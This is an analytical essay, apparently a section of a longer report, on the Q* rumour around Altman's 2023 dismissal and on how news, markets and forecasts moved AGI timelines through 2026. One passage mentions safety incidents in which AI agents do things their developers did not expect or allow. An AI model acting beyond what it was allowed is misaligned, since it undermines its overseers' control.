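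The Verge also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The spokesperson thus denied that Murati had confirmed the letter, but not that it existed. A spokesperson later told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not led to the board's actions, which again left open whether anyone had written to the board.

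Both sets of sources could have been telling the truth as they knew it. Researchers might have written a letter that reached only one director, or raised their concerns in a form that one person called a letter and another did not. Nobody has produced the letter, so its existence remains unconfirmed.

The evidence for Q* itself is better. The Information had reported on the project separately on the same Wednesday, in an article that its newsletter later called "a tad more circumspect" than the Reuters story. The article described a technical advance led by Sutskever earlier in 2023, which Pachocki and Sidor used to build a model that could solve math problems it hadn't seen before. It also reported that a demonstration had circulated inside OpenAI in the preceding weeks and that the pace of development had alarmed some safety researchers. It did not mention a letter to the board.

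Altman also came close to confirming Q*. When The Verge's Alex Heath asked him about it a week after his return, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. The Decoder reasoned that he could easily have denied the story if it had been invented. BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* reports that Murati said the events had nothing to do with AI safety.

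### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The four directors' only public reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, so he could in principle have been hiding a discovery, but Q* would have been hard to hide from them. Sutskever was one of the four, and if The Information is right, he had led the research behind the project and would not have needed Altman or a letter to tell him about it.

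OpenAI's managers ruled out a safety dispute almost immediately. In the Saturday memo, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap wrote that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices. Two days later, Shear, who had asked about the board's reasoning before taking the job, wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" (Shear, 2023).

Some readers thought the word "specific" left room for a more general disagreement about safety. Shear had also learned the reasons from the directors, and Bloomberg reported that he couldn't get them in writing. He went further in a later interview, saying he didn't think Altman and the board differed significantly in their beliefs about AI timelines or danger. If he is right, the dismissal wasn't a sign that the directors expected AGI sooner than Altman did, though they and Altman could all have expected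 it soon.

Toner, who left the board that month, wrote that the decision was about the directors' ability to supervise the company and that they hadn't wanted to slow its work. She had first-hand knowledge, but also an interest in answering critics who accused the board of trying to stop AI development.

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted the most thorough investigation. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The firm also judged that the board had described its reasons accurately in its original statement.

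If the directors had dismissed Altman over a letter about a dangerous discovery, they would have been acting on a concern about safety or the pace of development, so WilmerHale's findings are strong evidence against the first Reuters version. But the public has only the summary, which doesn't mention Q* or a letter, and OpenAI published it while expressing full confidence in Altman. According to The New Yorker, nobody released a written report of the investigation.

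WilmerHale's review found that the board had acted within its discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". In other words, the board was allowed to fire him but did not have to. Fortune (2024) overstated this conclusion when it wrote that the firm had found that the board should not have fired him.

Toner gave a fuller account on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to remove her. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that all four concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

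Toner's account helps explain how people could describe the dismissal both as unrelated to safety and as partly about it. A director may not object to a product's release but still be alarmed if the chief executive misdescribes its safety checks. WilmerHale could classify that as a loss of trust, and Toner could reasonably regard it as a threat to the board's safety work, without either assuming that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough.

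Sutskever gave his account in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Sutskever testified that he had written a long memo about Altman for the independent directors, and that much of the evidence came from Murati. In the memo, he mainly accused Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another. He also said that he had been thinking about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

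In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, an investigation in The New Yorker. It reports that Sutskever sent secret memos to three other directors in the autumn of 2023, after weeks of private discussion about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. The memos and supporting documents came to about 70 pages and included claims that Altman had misled executives and directors about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI well before Q*, and called the collected material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, found the magazine's reporting consistent with his own earlier coverage, with a handful of new details.

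The order of events also counts against Q* as the main cause. Altman told the summit on 16 November that he had seen a major advance "in the last couple weeks", which many people later took as a reference to Q*. But Toner said she and the other directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him in late October, and Sutskever's doubts went back at least a year. A letter about Q* in November could have made the directors act sooner, but it couldn't have started their discussions.

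A late event may still have triggered the board's decision, because WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry. Toner explained the haste more simply, saying the directors expected Altman to fight back as soon as he suspected anything. None of these later accounts identifies a letter as the trigger, though lawyers had plenty of opportunity to ask about one.

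Beliefs about AGI may still have influenced the decision. According to The New Yorker, Sutskever's doubts about Altman grew as he became convinced that the company was close to building AGI. A chief executive's dishonesty matters more to someone who thinks the company will soon control an extremely powerful technology. Sutskever could have become convinced over several years of steady progress, so his belief isn't evidence of a single secret result. His belief also can't explain the votes of the other three directors, whose support he needed.

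### What became of Q*

Outsiders first tried to work out what Q* was from its name. In reinforcement learning, Q*(s, a) stands for the total reward that a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and makes the best possible choices from then on. In the simplest case:

Q*(s, a) = r + γ × max Q*(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number, usually slightly below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The system looks for the next action a′ with the highest value. For a mathematical problem, s could be the steps written so far and a the next step, so a model that had learned these values could pick promising steps and abandon bad ones. Other people thought the name referred to A*, a method for finding the shortest route through a network. Both guesses were reasonable, but a project's code name is poor evidence of how it works.

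In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing a reasoning technology called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series, which news outlets identified as the result of Strawberry. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The company said the model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

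These results fit The Information's 2023 reporting on the research. By its account, Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to test whether language models would do better with more time and computing power for each answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose when it spent longer thinking. OpenAI's credits for o1 also list Sutskever, Pachocki and Sidor, the three researchers The Information had connected with Q*.

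Q* was therefore very likely an early stage of the work that led to o1. It is much less certain how similar the two were. The link depends on press reports that Q* became Strawberry and Strawberry became o1, and OpenAI didn't mention Q* when it announced o1. Researchers could have kept the general aim and replaced most of the method in the ten months in between. The Information reported, for example, that Sutskever's advance involved training on computer-generated data, which is different from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

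Both the alarmed and the dismissive reactions from 2023 now look partly wrong. Two people familiar with Q* told The Atlantic at the time that they doubted it was impressive enough to cause existential dread, and o1 was indeed far from AGI. Gary Marcus mocked the reported breakthrough by pointing out that Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's technology, had claimed that Australia didn't exist. But Bing's mistakes revealed little about unreleased research. Companies soon made reinforcement learning for reasoning central to training their models, so the optimistic researchers seem to have been right that the work was important.

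That success does little to support the claim that Q* cost Altman his job. For the original Reuters account to be right, Q* had to be a real advance, a letter about it had to reach the board, and the letter had to influence the decision. Suppose a reader in 2023 had given the first claim a 70% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first was true, and the third a 20% chance if the first two were true. The chance that the whole account was right would have been:

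0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 7%

If o1 then made the reader certain that Q* was a real advance, the chance would rise only to 10%. The reader might add a little more because a source who was right about Q* may also have been right about the letter. But someone who had seen a demonstration of the model wouldn't necessarily have known what four directors were discussing in private.

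## How news moved expectations, from Q* to 2026

A serious possibility that Q* had led to Altman's firing was enough reason to revise a forecast of AGI. How far the forecast should have moved depends on how much more likely the news was if OpenAI had made a breakthrough than if it hadn't.

### How far a rumour should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

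odds after the news = odds before × P(news if true) / P(news if false)

Suppose a reader in November 2023 gave a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that OpenAI had found something close to AGI. If a board is twice as likely to suddenly dismiss its chief executive when the company has made such a discovery, the dismissal raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 9, or 53%. If it is equally likely either way, the reader should stay at 10%.

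The forecast for AGI itself should move less. Suppose the reader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if the discovery is real and a 15% chance if it isn't. Before the news, the overall chance by 2030 is:

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 15% = 18.5%

The probability of AGI by 2030 rises to about 21% if Altman's dismissal was twice as likely with a discovery as without one, and to about 33% if it was ten times as likely. Even someone who found the rumour very persuasive would have had good reason to expect AGI after 2030.

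The later evidence about the board's motives brings the likelihood ratio close to one. The directors had stopped trusting Altman, which could have happened at a company with no new research. Someone who went from 10% to 53% because of the dismissal should therefore have moved most of the way back to 10%.

Q* was probably real progress, so forecasters had reason to give the research some weight in its own right. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, anyone could judge the work by its results. A forecaster who raised their probability of AGI because of o1 and also kept the increase from the Q* rumour would count the same advance twice.

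Repeated coverage creates a similar error. Suppose a reader sees three articles about the letter and treats each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of two. The combined ratio is eight, which raises a 10% probability to 47%. If all three articles rely on the same two anonymous sources, the ratio should stay near two, which raises the probability only to about 18%.

Under Bayes' rule, readers should also revise their estimates slightly when there is no news. Suppose news like this has a 20% chance of appearing in a given month if OpenAI has made a discovery, and a 10% chance if it hasn't. A month without such news should lower a reader's estimate that there has been a discovery from 10% to 9%. Uneventful months rarely make headlines, so people who revise their forecasts only in response to headlines will tend to drift towards earlier dates.

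Corrections don't always undo the effect of a false report. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a fire started near a cupboard full of paint and gas cylinders, then learn that the cupboard was empty. Many still mention the paint when they explain the fire. A correction works better if it comes with another explanation of what happened.

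Those experiments suggest why the Q* theory might have lasted, since months passed before the public heard a fuller explanation of the dismissal. People could also have forgotten Q* but still expected AGI sooner because of it. However, the experiments use short invented stories, so they can't show what happened to anyone's AGI forecast.

### How the story spread

Some people suspected a secret discovery before Reuters reported one. On the weekend after the dismissal, Elon Musk wrote that the public should know the board's reasons because advanced AI was so powerful and risky. When another X user suggested there might be a "bombshell variable" the public didn't know about, Musk replied, "Exactly." Mollman (2023) collected these posts for Fortune in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*.

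On Thursday 23 November, the day after the Reuters report, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Mollman reported that Musk replied that something had frightened Sutskever enough to make him want Altman gone, and asked what it was. Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions but hadn't said that anything had scared him.

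Andreessen's question assumed that Sutskever had seen something, and people who tried to answer it accepted that assumption. It was also hard to refute, because Andreessen hadn't made a claim. The question appealed to people who disagreed about the dangers of AI. Andreessen ridiculed those who feared AI, while Musk had warned about it for years. Musk also had a commercial interest, since his company xAI had released Grok, a competitor to ChatGPT, earlier that month.

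Mollman called the reason for the dismissal a mystery, but his summary of the Reuters report left out that the reporters hadn't seen the letter and couldn't verify what Q* could do. He also didn't mention The Verge's denial. Someone who read only his summary would have had good reason to give the letter more weight than Reuters' evidence supported.

An early headline on the Reuters story went further, stating that the letter to the board had precipitated the dismissal. A commenter on the Manifold market *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* linked to a copy on Nasdaq's website, whose web address still contains the words "precipitated by letter to board about AI". Reuters' final headline placed the warning before the dismissal but no longer stated that one had caused the other.

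The crisis also gave traders in this market a reason to expect a later announcement of AGI. One comment predicted that the new board, with Microsoft more influential, would set a higher bar for claiming AGI and ending Microsoft's access. A trader could agree without changing their view of the technology, so a change in the market's price would be poor evidence of a change in anyone's timeline.

By 4 December, other traders seemed to think that Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had played no part in the dismissal, according to *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a roundup of prediction markets on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That was twelve days after the Reuters report and three months before WilmerHale's findings.

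Traders bet 1.7 million mana on a separate Manifold market about why the board had acted. The results were hard to interpret at first because users could add their own answers, and many overlapped, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". Eventually the leading answers, apart from "we won't know", were all versions of one explanation, that the directors thought Altman was manipulating them to get rid of Toner. Traders in a second market, where the answers didn't overlap, favored the same explanation and gave a low probability to a discovery of AGI.

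Toner's account in May 2024 fits what the traders expected. They may have underrated Q* as research, depending on what counts as a breakthrough. But they seem to have been right early on to doubt that a discovery had caused the dismissal, which was the question that mattered for the likelihood ratio. People who followed these markets had little reason to keep an earlier AGI date because of the crisis.

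The wider public may have reacted differently, since far more people see a post by Musk than a Manifold price. Search data could show how much attention the story attracted, but not what people concluded from it. Someone who searches for "AGI" may have just learned the term or may be checking a claim they don't believe.

### Forecasts on either side of the crisis

The most direct test of whether the OpenAI crisis changed AGI forecasts would compare forecasts from early November 2023 with those from mid-December. Metaculus is a good source because its users update their forecasts continuously. But AI companies also released several models in those weeks, so the crisis might not explain any shift.

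In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured how the Metaculus date for general AI changed around 30 dates on which leading companies released models. They compared the median 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The releases included Grok 1 on 3 November 2023, Claude 2.1 on 21 November and Google's Gemini 1.0 on 6 December.

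The days from 17 to 22 November fall inside all three of these windows. If the Metaculus date moved earlier, the cause could have been Q*, Gemini or something else. If it didn't move, the rumour of a discovery could have made forecasters expect AGI sooner, while the threat by almost all of OpenAI's staff to leave made them expect delays at the leading company, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

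New forecasters could also have moved the median, because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. On a question with 1,000 forecasters, the 50 most recent forecasts would have about 56% of the weight, so publicity that brought in 50 people who already expected AGI soon could have moved the date earlier.

On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters predicted whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Andrews and Farboodi report that by autumn 2023 the crowd's probability was consistently above 95%, so even complete belief in the Q* story could have raised it by only a few points. The forecasts on this question therefore can't show whether forecasters took the story seriously.

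Over longer periods, the general AI date did move earlier. In March 2023 it was around 2033, and by February 2025 it was April 2030. During those 23 months, the leading companies released more than a dozen major models. The board crisis could have contributed to the change, but so could any of those models.

Surveys of AI researchers don't isolate the effect either. AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey, which found the thirteen-year shift in the date for HLMI, before the dismissal. The next survey, in December 2024, found a further shift of five years, but ten of the release dates that Andrews and Farboodi studied, including o1's, fell between the two surveys. The mix of respondents may also have changed.

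The general public's expectations barely changed. In Public First's polls of Americans, the share who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s was 56% in 2023 and 55% in May 2024. If each poll had about 2,000 respondents, the sampling error on the difference is about three points either way, so the polls could have missed a lasting rise of two points, but probably not one of five. A larger rise could also have occurred and faded by May.

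None of these comparisons isolates an effect of the board crisis on anyone's AGI date. An experiment in November 2023 could have measured the effect of the Reuters story, though not of the whole crisis. Half of a random sample would have read the story before giving a date, and the other half would have read an unrelated article. Repeating the question six months later, after a correction, would have shown whether any change lasted.

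### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later events

The same test is easier to apply to ChatGPT, because the forecast changed much more. On 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) reported a median about seven years earlier on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Both launches happened between these dates, so the two medians don't show how much of the change came from each.

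The trend toward earlier dates also began before ChatGPT. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that the forecast date had moved later throughout 2021, then quickly moved earlier in 2022 and 2023. The probability on the Metaculus question about human-level AI before 2040 followed a similar path, rising steeply from January to June 2022 and again after ChatGPT came out.

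The Decoder's undated article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* puts the median forecast for general AI at October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. The median was already 2040 just before ChatGPT launched, so forecasters who followed the field closely seem to have made about two-thirds of that 26-year reduction before the launch.

Someone in the forum discussion fitted a straight line to the Metaculus dates and found that the forecast was moving about 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. If that trend had continued, the forecast made on 9 October 2025 would have been for that same day. No system had met the conditions by then, and the median forecast that month was June 2033.

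The steady fall was a sign that forecasters were reacting too slowly. A good forecast already includes every change the forecaster expects to make. Anyone who knew in 2022 that they would bring their date forward by five years in 2023 should have done so immediately. The forecasts could still fall for years if one surprise followed another, but forecasters had no reason to assume the surprises would keep coming in the same direction.

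The next table compares the Metaculus dates for general AI on either side of several events.

| Event | Date before | Date after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 2040 (October 2022) | About 2033 (March 2023) | About 7 years earlier |
| OpenAI board crisis, o1 and o3 | About 2033 (March 2023) | April 2030 (February 2025) | About 3 years earlier |
| *AI 2027* | April 2030 (February 2025) | July 2032 (August 2025) | 27 months later |
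| GPT-5 | July 2032 (August 2025) | June 2033 (October 2025) | 11 months later |
| Events of March to October 2026 | September 2032 (March 2026) | November 2030 (October 2026) | 22 months earlier |

OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024, and the median forecast was at its earliest two months later. But o1 had come out only three months before o3, and medians from two dates nearly two years apart can't separate any effect of o3 from any effect of o1.

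*AI 2027* was one of the most widely read AI forecasts of 2025, yet the Metaculus date for AGI moved later in the months around its publication. The story may have persuaded some readers to expect AGI sooner, but if so, other changes outweighed that effect on Metaculus. Its readers and Metaculus users also only partly overlap.

Part of the move to later dates came simply from waiting. In February 2025 the forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI within the next 20 months. If forecasters had spread that evenly, 7.5 points would have expired by August, and the new median would be the point where the old curve reached:

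7.5% + 92.5% / 2 = 53.75%

Linear interpolation between the old 50% and 75% dates puts that 14 months after the old median, so waiting could explain about half of the 27-month delay.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Between August and October, the forecast date moved eleven months later. By the same calculation, two months of waiting could account for about five of those months, and the rest would fit disappointment with the model. But the August forecast may already have included some reactions to GPT-5, and Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September could also have affected the October forecast. The evidence that GPT-5 moved expectations later is therefore suggestive at best.

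In 2026 the forecast date moved earlier despite the effect of waiting. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both came out during those months. Voss reports Gary Marcus's view that Astra set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index without breaking the existing trend. Astra gave forecasters who already expected that trend to continue little reason to change their dates, but it gave those who had expected a slowdown a much better one.

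Safety incidents and pauses are harder to interpret than model releases. When AI agents do something their developers didn't expect or allow, people may expect AGI sooner because the agents seem more capable than they thought, or later because the company may stop training or a government may step in. The median forecast could therefore barely move even if many forecasters changed their estimates a lot in opposite directions. It would help to ask forecasters separately when AGI would arrive without a slowdown and how likely a slowdown is.

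The clearest case of a single piece of news changing forecasts came in November 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved theirs earlier within five days of METR's report on Anthropic. They gave dates before and after the report, and named it as their biggest reason for the change. This is much better evidence than exists for Q*, although it concerns only three forecasters who follow METR's work closely.

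### Whether new models usually bring the date forward

Looking at many releases together should reduce the influence of any one unrelated event. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. The Metaculus median moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13. If the median were equally likely to move in either direction, the chance of 17 or more earlier moves would be about 29%, so the count isn't good evidence that a typical release moves AGI forecasts earlier.

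This result is less surprising because forecasters already expect companies to release better models. A new one should bring the date forward only if it is better than they expected. The count also does not measure the size of each change. The windows overlap, especially in 2025, when there were 16 release dates, so one good model can influence the result for several others.

### What bond prices add

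Andrews and Farboodi were mainly interested in investors, who lose money if they are wrong. They used US government bonds because standard economic theory links long-term interest rates to what people expect from the future. In simplified form:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

Here γ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable as people get richer. If investors think AI will make them much richer, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. The "extreme outcome" could be human extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Expecting either would also push rates up, because saving would seem pointless.

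In fact, yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around model releases and stayed lower for weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases where the Metaculus date had moved earlier (p = .007 in the shorter window, after correcting for the number of bonds tested). They found no significant change around the other 13.

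Investors and Metaculus users may therefore have been responding to some of the same news. But taken literally, the simple theory has the strange implication that the releases either lowered expected growth or made extinction or unlimited abundance seem less likely. If the explanation is lower growth, then with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and 30 releases lowered it by almost 1.5 points.

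Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. Good news about AI might enrich people who save a large share of their wealth, and their savings could push rates down. It might also make US government debt look safer by raising expected tax revenue. The same fall in yields is consistent with optimism, pessimism or a change in who gets rich, so nobody can convert it into an AGI date.

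The result also depends on which models a researcher includes. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the sample to 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. With both groups combined, the effect was close to zero.

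The Metaculus date moved similarly around open and closed releases, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between cases where the date had moved earlier and cases where it had moved later. If investors were mainly reacting to when AGI would arrive, the two kinds of release should have affected yields similarly. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI, or about how much companies will borrow to use it.

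A simpler doubt is whether bond markets reacted to the releases at all. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi looked at releases from 2023 and 2024. They had expected yields to move more than usual around those dates, sometimes up and sometimes down. Yields moved by ordinary amounts but tended to fall.

Unrelated events complicate this evidence, as they do for the board crisis. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse alone could easily have moved bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they left out any one date, so the collapse doesn't explain their overall finding. The same check is impossible for the board crisis because it is a single event.

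### How press reports change a forecast

News about forecasts also changes people's expectations, and it can be wrong even when the forecast was clear. On 12 October 2026, Voss published an article under the headline "Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034". The researcher was Daniel Kokotajlo. The introduction made the change sound new ("Now he's moved it"), but the article itself dated it to January, nine months earlier.

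By October the news was out of date. A reader who took the headline as new would have moved their own date later, even though Kokotajlo had been moving his earlier that year. In April he had moved his median for an automated coder up to mid-2028, and in August he moved it slightly earlier again.

The article also repeated the confusion of January's coverage. It described 2034 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI, but a few lines later gave "around 2034" as the date for superintelligence. It also presented the change from 2027 to 2034 as a seven-year delay in one person's forecast, but 2027 was the date in the *AI 2027* story, not his own median when the story came out.

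Voss then wrote that Kokotajlo "isn't alone in that reassessment" and listed other sceptics. Much of this evidence was also old: a remark by François Chollet from 2024, comments by Gary Marcus from January 2025, the AAAI survey from March 2025 and Tim Dettmers's prediction from December 2025. Chollet and Marcus had doubted language models for years, so they hadn't reassessed anything. The article gave the dates, but a quick reader could easily have thought that several experts had recently become more pessimistic.

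Headlines can also make AGI seem closer than forecasters think. The Decoder announced that Metaculus predicted "human like AI" by 2026, but that date came from the site's easier question about weakly general AI. The same article gave October 2031 for the harder question, whose conditions are closer to what most people mean by AGI. The forum post from March 2023 put forecasts for both questions in its title, so readers could see that the dates were about eight years apart.

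These errors can also affect later forecasts. Teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament cited the Metaculus date as a reason for their own, and survey respondents who spend a few minutes on a question may rely on whatever date they remember from the news. If they remember 2034 as Kokotajlo's date for AGI, the next survey could record that misreading as new expert opinion.
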